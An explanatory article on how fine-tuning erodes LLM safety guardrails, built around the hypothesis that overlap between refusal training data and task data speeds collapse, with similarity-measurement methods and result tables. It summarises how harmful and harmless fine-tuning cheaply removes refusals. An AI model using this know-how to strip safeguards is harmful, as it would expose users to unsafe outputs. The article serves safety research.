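# Does Similarity Between Safety-Alignment Data and Fine-Tuning Data Cause Guardrail Collapse?

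## How is a model's safety behaviour trained in, and how does later fine-tuning weaken it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn during training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call this trained tendency a guardrail. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a new task, often leads the model to answer requests it used to refuse. This can happen even when every new training example is harmless. There are several competing explanations. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that a guardrail weakens more when the new task's examples are similar to those that taught the model to refuse.

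### Training a model to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) in a vast and mostly unfiltered body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A pre-trained model has learned a lot of language and general knowledge, but it only continues text. If a user asks it for bomb-making instructions, it may produce an unrelated sentence instead of helping or refusing.

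In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers until it responds to what users ask. On its own, this stage produces a model that follows harmful instructions too. Hsiung and colleagues tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 general conversations and no safety examples, and it gave unsafe answers to 63% of their harmful test requests.

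In safety alignment, developers collect harmful requests, write or generate a refusal for each, and train the model on the pairs so that it learns to refuse. These pairs are the safety-alignment data, also called upstream data because they come before any later task. In one pair from the set that Hsiung and colleagues used, someone asks how people get high on model glue. The answer declines to explain, warns that inhaling glue can cause brain damage or death, and suggests addiction services. The questions in that set come from BeaverTails, a public collection of safety prompts, and the answers come from Meta's aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the resulting guardrail resembles Meta's. With about 7,700 of these pairs in the training mix, the share of unsafe answers dropped from 63% to 3%.

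Commercial developers usually go further, and many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Meta gave Llama-2-Chat both instruction tuning and repeated rounds of this feedback training on safety data. Developers rarely publish their full training methods, though, and outsiders seldom see a commercial model's safety-alignment data, so Hsiung and colleagues had to build their own guardrail.

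### What fine-tuning changes

Other organisations often fine-tune an aligned model further. For example, a company that wants a tutoring chatbot for schools may train the model on its own examples, called the task data or downstream data. If the developer has released the weights (an "open-weight" model), the company can download them and do the training itself. If the developer keeps the weights private (a "closed" model), it may still offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples through a programming interface, and the provider trains a separate copy that the customer can use without seeing the weights. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in a policy brief that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

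Task data often look harmless. Alpaca, for example, is a widely used set of about 52,000 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. In one pair, the user asks for three tips for staying healthy, and the answer is a numbered list recommending a balanced diet, exercise and enough sleep.

For each such pair, the training software computes how probable the model currently makes the target answer, given the request. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model gives the target answer a low chance. The gradient measures, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew. Moving the weights the opposite way is the change that the example calls for. The software averages the gradients over a batch of examples and takes a step:

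new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

This loss has no term for refusal. Training on a pair about healthy habits changes the weights to make its answer more probable. If some of those weights also support refusing, the change can unintentionally weaken refusals.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a scaling factor sets how strongly their product counts. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 add-on for it holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins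 and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a model's weights. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but it does not reliably preserve the guardrail.

### Measuring the damage

To see whether a guardrail has weakened, researchers give the model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. The most relevant set here is HEx-PHI, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm.

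Reading hundreds of answers from every version of every model would be slow, so researchers usually have another AI model judge them. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, had it mark each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share that received a 5, the worst mark. Hsiung and colleagues used BEAVER-DAM-7B, a smaller content-moderation model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. They call the percentage of unsafe answers the harmfulness score, while other researchers call much the same measure the attack success rate. Because Qi and colleagues count only answers with the worst mark, the two studies' percentages are not on the same scale, and comparisons are safest within one study.

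Automatic judges also make mistakes, and fine-tuning can cause them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. One Qwen3 model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49% after training on ARC, but this rise is weak evidence that the model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

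A model can also be safe without refusing, for example by answering a dangerous question with an explanation of the danger. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used separate judges for compliance and harm. The compliance figures were generally higher, and for their smallest Llama model the two measures often moved in opposite directions.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in October 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary datasets for a single epoch. For Llama, they used full fine-tuning at the officially recommended settings. Both models became less safe after fine-tuning on each dataset.

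| Model | Harmless task data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama gave harmful answers to 53 of 330 requests, up from one. Most requests still did not get a harmful answer, so "collapse" is a strong word for these figures. A higher learning rate and smaller batches made the damage worse. Extra epochs did not always do so, perhaps because an overtrained model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might make the model forget its alignment, or that there might be a built-in tension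 between being helpful and being harmless. Their experiments did not distinguish between these explanations.

Both of those models are old now. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on small open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They wrote 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs with the help of another AI model, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and trained each model on them for one epoch with LoRA. They then measured how often each model complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. After training in English, Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.2-1B's rose only from 34.5% to 38.4%. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, but it had hardly any guardrail to begin with, and it also became less responsive to harmless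 requests, which suggests general deterioration.

These figures come from a rather aggressive setting. With the LoRA scaling factor cut to a quarter, Gemma-3-1B rose only to 44.1%, still a clear loss of safety. The larger Gemma-3-4B barely changed after training in English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found mixed results. Harmfulness tended to rise in the first epoch or two and then fall, and some models ended up safer than they began. In tests for *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to undo a model's safeguards, harmless fine-tuning, both full and LoRA, also raised harmfulness with little loss of capability. So the effect still occurs in newer models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the training recipe, and sometimes it is absent.

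### The overlap hypothesis

None of this explains why some harmless data do more damage than others. Earlier researchers had noticed that list-style examples in Alpaca, similar to the three health tips, were among the most damaging. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that the explanation lay in the data used to train the guardrail.

Hsiung and colleagues hypothesise that the guardrail is more likely to collapse if the task data are highly similar to the safety-alignment data, because training formed it "on a narrow distribution" of examples. If the similarity is low, they expect the guardrail to be less prone to overfitting and better able to withstand fine-tuning. They measure similarity by comparing the model's representations of the texts, which are vectors of internal activations, using cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors.

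Hsiung and colleagues also put the idea more strongly, saying they expected high similarity to be the "root cause" of the vulnerability. Their results support the weaker claim that, for a given model and task, guardrails built on less similar data last longer, with differences of up to 10.33 percentage points. To be the root cause, similarity would have to be at work nearly everywhere guardrails fail. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report severe collapse after only 100 harmless examples and attribute it to a different mechanism.

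Hsiung and colleagues released a preprint on the hypothesis in June 2025 and presented it on 19 July 2025 at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. The same seven authors had an earlier manuscript, *Your Task May Vary*, on the review site OpenReview. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) lists that manuscript under 2025.

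The overlap hypothesis is distinct from the simpler claim that fine-tuning on harmful data removes refusals. Strong evidence supports the simpler claim. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Five training steps on the same ten examples raised the rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50%. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 harmless ones, and unsafe answers rose from 4% to 98%.

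The training examples directly teach the model to comply, so these results can be explained without overlap. The overlap hypothesis is about how the safety-alignment data relates to the fine-tuning data, and it implies that the same harmless task could be risky for a model aligned on one set of refusals and fairly safe for a model aligned on another.

Harmful task data make it hard to isolate the effect of overlap with the safety-alignment data, because they pair the same kind of harmful requests with compliant answers instead of refusals, which also trains the model to comply. Hsiung and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless tasks. The harmless ones, Alpaca and a set of chat summaries, are the cleaner test of overlap, since examples such as a list of health tips do not train a model to help with crime.

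## How is the similarity between two datasets measured?

Measuring how similar a safety example is to a task requires a way to score the similarity of two texts and a rule for combining many such scores into one. Hsiung and colleagues score each pair of texts with a common method and take a simple average of the results. Other researchers have made different choices, and these can change which examples count as similar.

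### From a text to a vector

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state, and in Llama-2-7B it has 4,096 entries. Because the last token comes after all the others, its hidden state can carry information about the whole text, so researchers often use it to represent the text.

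Hsiung and colleagues run a request and its answer through a model and keep the final hidden state of the answer's last token. That token comes at the end of the third tip in the Alpaca pair about staying healthy, and at the end of a paragraph recommending addiction services in the safety pair about model glue.

The method comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who used it in *What is in Your Safe Data?* to find harmless examples that damage a guardrail. They searched for task examples close to harmful requests with compliant answers, whereas Hsiung and colleagues measured closeness to refusals. He and colleagues computed their vectors with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refuses harmful requests. Hsiung and colleagues used their Llama 2 model without safety training, so their vectors do not depend on any of the guardrails they later compared.

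### The cosine

For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 and both lengths are 1, so the cosine is 0.6. Doubling either vector doesn't change the score, because the cosine depends only on direction. Scores range from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction.

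### Sorting the safety examples

The appendix of the published paper gives this procedure:

1. Compute a vector for each of the 7,774 safety examples and for each example in the task data.
2. For each safety example, compute its cosine with every task example and take the mean.
3. Sort the safety examples by this mean.
4. Take the top n as the High-Sim subset, the bottom n as the Low-Sim subset and n random examples as the Random subset, with n equal to 1,000 or 5,000.

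The examples are sorted again for each task, so the High-Sim subset for Alpaca differs from the one for SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries. At the larger size, the High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets differ less than their labels suggest, because two subsets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226. Nearly half of the High-Sim subset is therefore also in the Low-Sim subset.

An equation in the main text describes a different method. For each task example, it takes the K safety examples with the highest cosine similarity to that example and pools them into the High-Sim subset. The Low-Sim subset pools the K safety examples least similar to each task example. Hsiung and colleagues' June 2025 preprint already contained both descriptions, which they present as one method.

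These measures can disagree. Suppose the task data consist of two examples with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and there are two safety examples, A and B.

| Safety example | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) | Mean | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

B is more similar to the task by mean similarity, but A is more similar by best match because it is identical to one of the task examples. With K = 1, the equation puts both A and B in the High-Sim subset, because A is the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) and B is the nearest neighbour of (0, 1). It also puts both in the Low-Sim subset, because B is the farthest from (1, 0) and A is the farthest from (0, 1).

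The averaging rule behaves differently because it reduces the whole task to one vector. If every vector has length 1, the mean of a safety example's cosines equals its dot product with the mean of the task vectors, here (0.5, 0.5). The mean may represent SAMSum fairly well, since every example is a chat and its summary. Alpaca mixes lists, arithmetic, code and much else, so its mean may lie far from most of its examples. A refusal that closely matches a few hundred Alpaca examples could then rank low. The overlap hypothesis doesn't specify whether a few near-matches or a general resemblance should cause guardrail collapse.

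Hsiung and colleagues probably used the averaging rule in their experiments. It yields subsets of exactly 1,000 or 5,000 examples, while the size of a pooled subset depends on how often the same safety example appears as a neighbour.

Either way, the comparison takes little compute. Scoring the 7,774 safety examples against one of the task datasets took about 5 to 10 minutes on a single GPU, including producing the vectors. Comparing every pair for Alpaca's 52,000 examples requires computing about 404 million cosines, but the averaging rule can avoid this by computing the mean task vector once. A provider can also store the safety vectors and reuse them for each new customer's data.

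### What the scores look like

Hsiung and colleagues plot the scores of the 1,000-example subsets against all four of their tasks, for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3-0.6B. They describe the High-Sim scores as narrow peaks at high values, and the Low-Sim scores as more spread out with a much lower mean, but give no numerical averages. The plots range from roughly 0 to 0.8 for Llama, 0.2 to 1 for Gemma and −0.4 to 1 for Qwen.

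The gap between the subsets confirms that the sorting worked, but it is not evidence that the score measures anything relevant to safety, because sorting by any score produces groups that differ in that score. Hsiung and colleagues also call the Low-Sim examples "representationally orthogonal" to the task, which would mean cosine similarities near 0. That description is too strong for Gemma, whose plotted scores start at around 0.2.

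The differing ranges point to a known problem, which researchers call anisotropy. The hidden states of many models share a large common component, so even unrelated texts get high cosines. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, but adding a third entry of 3 to both raises it to 0.9. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a study of 21 models, random vectors had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where each model's representations of different languages were most alike. A raw score of 0.9 from such a layer would therefore be little evidence that two datasets are similar.

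One very large entry in an activation vector can determine the cosine almost by itself. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, in its final layers. In the worst cases, there is little left to compare. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the pattern of cosines in twelve models, and the pattern in the base version of Gemma-3-1B barely matched any of the others, including that of its instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes this to noise and warns against reading it as a finding about Gemma.

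*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) calls raw cosine similarity unreliable for code models, so it measures the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs at each layer. This gives readers a baseline for comparing a score with that of unrelated inputs.

This probably has little effect on the overlap experiments, as long as the comparison stays within one model. The High-Sim, Random and Low-Sim subsets share the same common component, and the plotted scores are spread widely enough that the vectors cannot all point the same way. Comparing scores across models is riskier. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning provider could score a customer's data against several aligned models and fine-tune the one with the lowest similarity. Without a baseline for each model, the model with the lowest score might simply be the one whose vectors are most spread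 out.

### Layer, position and wording

Hsiung and colleagues say that their scores could depend on the choice of layer and prompting, but they report results for only one set of choices. Related work suggests that the layer matters a lot. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that most affect refusal by scaling the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counting how many harmless requests the model wrongly refused. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

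Li and colleagues then used the vectors from each layer of the Llama model, from the 11th to the 31st, to pick the 1,000 Alpaca examples that looked most dangerous, and fine-tuned the model on each selection. The examples picked with layer 13 did the most damage on all three of their safety tests. The final layer, which Hsiung and colleagues use, was worse at identifying harmful examples. This evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues sorted task examples for a fixed guardrail, not safety examples for a fixed task. But it suggests that High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets chosen with a middle layer might contain different examples and have different effects.

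The choice of reference set also matters. Li and colleagues score a task example by its cosine similarity to the average harmful answer minus its cosine similarity to the average refusal. When they dropped the refusals, the ranking got worse. Under this score, a task example close to refusals counts as safer, whereas the overlap hypothesis treats the same closeness as a hazard. Both could be right, because the score compares task examples and the hypothesis compares guardrails, but a similarity score can't be used to measure danger until someone has tested whether higher similarity means more danger or less.

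Researchers also choose which token positions to take the hidden states from. In tests for *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024), the hidden state at the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests best. That vector describes the request before any answer exists. Hsiung and colleagues use a vector from after the answer, which blends the topic of the request with the form of the reply. Others average the hidden states of all tokens. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a model with a different architecture from Llama's. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.9999 with the model's final internal state and 0.453 with averaged token outputs. A Mamba state differs from a Llama hidden state, so these figures do not carry over, but they show that two reasonable summaries of the same text can give very different similarity scores.

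A vector taken at the end of a refusal may reflect the refusal's length, tone and closing phrases more than what the user asked. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote all the refusals, and it has a distinctive style. Of the three examples that Hsiung and colleagues print, two, one about insulting Arabs and one about killing humans, open with the same 19 words, beginning "I cannot fulfill your request. I'm just an AI". All three close with general good advice. If the vectors mainly reflect style, the High-Sim subset for a task would largely consist of refusals written in a form similar to the task's answers.

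The findings of He and colleagues also support this. When they used last-token vectors to pick the 100 Alpaca examples closest to harmful ones, all 100 were lists or bullet points. A direct check would be to sort the refusals again with vectors from the end of the request and count how many change subsets. The published experiments do not include this check.

### Does closeness predict what training does?

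Examples with similar vectors may not have similar effects on the weights. He and colleagues tested this for closeness to harmful examples by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples. On Alpaca, the closest examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 71%, against 13% for random ones, and on Dolly to 31.8%, against 8.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ranking was reversed, with 18.3% harmful answers after training on the 100 closest examples and 47.3% after training on the 100 most distant. He and her co-authors were not very surprised, since a representation reflects how a model encodes a text, not how training on it would change the weights.

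Gradients address that directly. Suppose a model takes one training step on example z with learning rate η. The loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η × (gradient for z · gradient for z′)

If the dot product is large, training on z also helps the model learn z′, while a negative dot product means that training on z undoes some of what the model learned from z′. The dot product is arguably the more natural measure for the overlap question because it estimates whether training on a task example makes a refusal less likely.

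Comparing gradients can also reveal links between texts that look nothing alike. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of the code examples with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Insecure code scored higher than matched secure code 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. The Qwen figure is modest, and the paper also found that scores do not always transfer from one model to another.

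The main objection to comparing gradients used to be the amount of computation, since a full gradient has billions of entries. Reddy and colleagues compress the gradients and compute them only for the last four blocks of layers, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The approximation is still limited because it holds only for a small step from the current weights, while fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. Guo and colleagues selected harmless examples by gradient conflict and found that the degree of conflict affected how severe the damage was, but low-conflict examples still did a lot of damage.

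Other measures use the model's weights or a single direction in its representations. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines an Overlap Score, which measures how much a fine-tuning update moves the weights that alignment is most sensitive to. Despite its name, the score does not compare two datasets. *DataShield* (2026) ranks task examples by how far they shift the model's representations along a "compliance direction", which separates compliant answers from refusals.

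### Measures that leave the model out

The measures above all depend on a particular model, whereas a separate text-embedding model gives a score that does not. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, but they do not train the hidden states of chat models this way. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an embedding model to check whether the open model OLMo 2 reproduces its training examples. In one case, OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice question with the same arithmetic, working and correct answer as a training example, but the four wrong options were different. The embedding model gave the pair a similarity score of 0.986.

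String matching gave the same pair only 0.699, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for a match. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance (the fewest single-character edits that turn one text into the other) to the length of the longer text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine in ten of the examples that OLMo 2 had memorised, and they found that it also gave longer texts lower scores. But the cut-off of 0.95 for embeddings was chosen by hand, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found, across nineteen embedding models, that a few oversized entries can dominate the cosines of their embeddings too.

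For the overlap question, the bigger limitation is that an embedding score doesn't depend on which model is being fine-tuned. The score is useful for finding near-copies, such as paraphrased refusals in a task dataset. It cannot detect texts that differ in meaning but have similar representations inside a given model, such as a list of health tips and a list of instructions for a crime.

A third approach treats each dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over possible prompts. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines "context overlap" as the set of prompts that have a non-zero probability under both distributions (their shared support). Pin-Yu Chen, the lead author, also co-wrote the overlap paper. This definition usefully separates prompts from answers, whereas a last-token vector combines them.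 The theory compares the two datasets' answers using KL divergence.

Shared support is hard to use in practice, though. A prompt counts only if it could appear in both datasets, so two paraphrases of the same question don't count as overlap unless both distributions could produce the same wording. No one knows the full distribution behind a real dataset, either. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues judged overlap by the kind of prompts in each dataset. They used Orca, a collection of general instructions, as the alignment data, and assumed that Alpaca overlapped with it heavily and a set of code-editing requests overlapped little. Because Orca is not a collection of refusals, their "context overlap" could easily rank the same tasks in a different order from the cosine scores of Hsiung and colleagues.

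## What happened when only the alignment data were varied?

To test the overlap hypothesis directly, Hsiung and colleagues kept the task fixed and trained several guardrails, each on a different part of the same collection of refusals. The idea came from a smaller pilot on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### The pilot

He et al. had found that the harmless Alpaca examples closest to harmful ones did a lot of damage, and that most of them were lists. Hsiung et al. considered whether lists in particular are dangerous, perhaps because their representations are similar to those of Meta's refusals, or whether any set of closely similar examples is dangerous because the model overfits to it.

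They sorted the Alpaca examples into groups with similar representations, so that each group held roughly one kind of question, such as maths or coding. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a group of list questions, and did the same with a group of closely similar examples from Dolly. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the 100 examples in each dataset that most resembled harmful data, following He and colleagues. The table gives the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning.

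| 100 harmless examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to harmful data | 40.67% | 52.33% |
| From one tight group | 56.33% | 68.67% |

The model scored 0% before fine-tuning and 75% after training on 100 openly harmful pairs. Training on 100 harmless questions from Dolly, including one that asks for the names of the four oceans, did nearly as much damage.

Hsiung and colleagues concluded that similarity within the task data is harmful, and that the problem is "not limited to list-format data". Their pilot only weakly supports the second claim. They chose the Alpaca group because it contained list questions, and all four examples they print from the Dolly group also have lists as answers. Testing a group of very similar coding or maths questions would have separated the effect of similarity from that of list format, but they report no such run.

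The size of the gap is also uncertain. He and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, and the standard deviations for their selected sets ranged from 2 to 17.4 points. Hsiung and colleagues give one figure per set, and their gaps are 15.7 and 16.3 points. With their version of the earlier selection method, Dolly's selected examples were also more damaging than Alpaca's, whereas He and colleagues had found Alpaca's far more damaging when they selected by representation. The two teams used different test questions and judges, which may explain the reversal.

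More importantly, the pilot measures how narrow the task data are, not their overlap with the alignment data. Nobody outside Meta can compute that overlap for this model. The list questions may have damaged the guardrails because they resembled Meta's refusals, or simply because 100 near-identical examples push the weights in much the same direction.

### Had the model seen the examples before?

Hsiung and colleagues also checked whether Meta might already have trained the model on these examples, which could have made it respond to them unusually. They used Min-K% Prob, a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). Text that a model was not trained on usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, while text from its training data tends to contain fewer. The method averages the probabilities of the k% least likely tokens, and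 a high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Hsiung and colleagues tried k = 5, 10 and 20 on the harmful pairs and on all four harmless sets. The averages were all below 25%, so they concluded that the examples were unlikely to be in the training data. In their June 2025 preprint, they had made the stronger claim that the check could "rule out this possibility", but they dropped that phrase from the published paper.

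The weaker wording is better because the method is not very reliable. Its inventors reported an average AUC of 0.72, which means that it ranks a seen text and an unseen one correctly about 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That figure may be too high, because the benchmark used Wikipedia passages from before and after a cut-off date, and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that the method was telling the two periods apart instead of detecting membership. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) cites several other studies in which methods of this kind largely failed without such differences. Hsiung and colleagues also had no reference texts that Llama-2-7B-Chat had definitely seen, so it is hard to judge what counts as a low average.

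Even a better test would have detected only copies, so it could not have shown whether Meta's refusals resembled the lists. To settle that, Hsiung and colleagues needed a model whose safety-alignment data they had chosen themselves.

### Building the guardrails

The researchers started from the base version of Llama-2-7B and instruction-tuned it on 52,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of 200,000. The smaller set was enough for their purposes. On MT-Bench, where another AI model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, a model trained on all 200,000 conversations scored 7.06, while one trained on 52,000 scored 6.93 and took about a quarter of the time to train.

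Hsiung and colleagues mixed the BeaverTails refusals into these conversations. One model received no refusals, another received all 7,774, and the rest received 5,000 or 1,000, chosen as the High-Sim, Random or Low-Sim subset for a given task. They trained each model for three epochs, which took about ten hours on eight GPUs.

The 20 versions of Llama-2-7B differ only in which refusals they were trained on, or in how many. Sixteen are High-Sim and Low-Sim models, one of each for every combination of the four tasks and two subset sizes. The other four are two Random models, one model trained on all the refusals, and one trained on none.

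The four tasks were:

- **Lists:** 100 examples from the list group in the pilot, such as the three tips for staying healthy.
- **Harmful pairs:** 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which Qi and colleagues had written.
- **Alpaca:** about 52,000 general instructions with answers.
- **SAMSum:** about 16,000 chats with summaries.

Hsiung and colleagues classify the lists as a harmful task because of the damage they do, although their content is harmless. The two small tasks involved about 25 weight updates and took three minutes. Alpaca involved roughly 2,400 updates and SAMSum about 750.

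After each run, the researchers measured the model's harmfulness score on HEx-PHI. Almost all the reported scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits a set of 300 requests instead of the original 330. If so, each additional unsafe answer raises the score by a third of a point.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

The table shows harmfulness scores in per cent, before and after fine-tuning. The "before" figures for High-Sim and Low-Sim are averages over the four tasks.

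| Safety-alignment data | Before | Lists | Harmful pairs | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33 | 79.00 | 75.33 | 55.33 | 55.67 |
| All 7,774 | 3.33 | 69.67 | 64.00 | 32.33 | 29.67 |
| 5,000 High-Sim | 7.00 | 74.33 | 67.00 | 44.67 | 39.00 |
| 5,000 Random | 6.67 | 72.67 | 66.67 | 41.33 | 36.67 |
| 5,000 Low-Sim | 6.67 | 71.67 | 69.67 | 39.67 | 35.67 |
| 1,000 High-Sim | 21.67 | 78.33 | 76.67 | 48.33 | 55.00 |
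| 1,000 Random | 21.67 | 77.00 | 76.33 | 56.33 | 48.67 |
| 1,000 Low-Sim | 21.33 | 76.67 | 76.33 | 45.33 | 47.67 |

The results for fine-tuning on Alpaca, with 5,000 refusals as the alignment data, follow the pattern that the hypothesis predicts. Before fine-tuning, all three models gave unsafe answers to about 7% of the requests. Afterward, the rate was 44.67% for the High-Sim model, 41.33% for the Random model and 39.67% for the Low-Sim model. High-Sim and Low-Sim differ by 5 points, or 15 of the 300 requests. All three guardrails lost most of their strength, and the choice of refusals affected how much remained.

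The model that never had a guardrail gave unsafe answers to 55.33% of requests after training on Alpaca. The High-Sim guardrail still lowered that rate by about 11 points and the Low-Sim guardrail by about 16, so the Low-Sim guardrail preserved nearly 50% more protection.

Much less protection survived fine-tuning on the two small tasks. After 100 list examples, the models trained on 1,000 refusals scored between 76.67% and 78.33%, while the model without any safety training scored 79.00%. The guardrails had practically disappeared whichever refusals were used, and High-Sim and Low-Sim differed by less than 2 points. The harmful pairs had a similar effect.

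Only one result goes against the hypothesis: on harmful pairs with 5,000 refusals, the Low-Sim model did worse than the High-Sim model (69.67% against 67.00%). Harmful pairs train a model directly to comply, so the similarity of the refusals may matter less there. But among the other models in the study, the High-Sim versions did clearly worse on the same task, so this result may be a fluke.

The usefulness scores mostly suggest that guardrails didn't seem more durable just because the models learned less from the task. On SAMSum, Hsiung and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words a model's summaries shared with 819 reference summaries. The models with 5,000 refusals scored 50.31% (High-Sim), 51.16% (Random) and 50.09% (Low-Sim). At 1,000 refusals, the Low-Sim model was both the safest of the three and the best summariser, scoring 51.22% against 45.49% for High-Sim. MT-Bench scores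 after training on Alpaca varied, but not in a consistent order.

### Four more models

Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also ran it on Alibaba's very small Qwen-3-0.6B, with 5,000 refusals only. The June 2025 preprint did not include the Qwen model. The table shows how many points worse the High-Sim model ended than the Low-Sim model, without any added defence. A negative number means that the Low-Sim model was worse.

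| Model | Refusals | Lists | Harmful pairs | Alpaca | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,000 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 12.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
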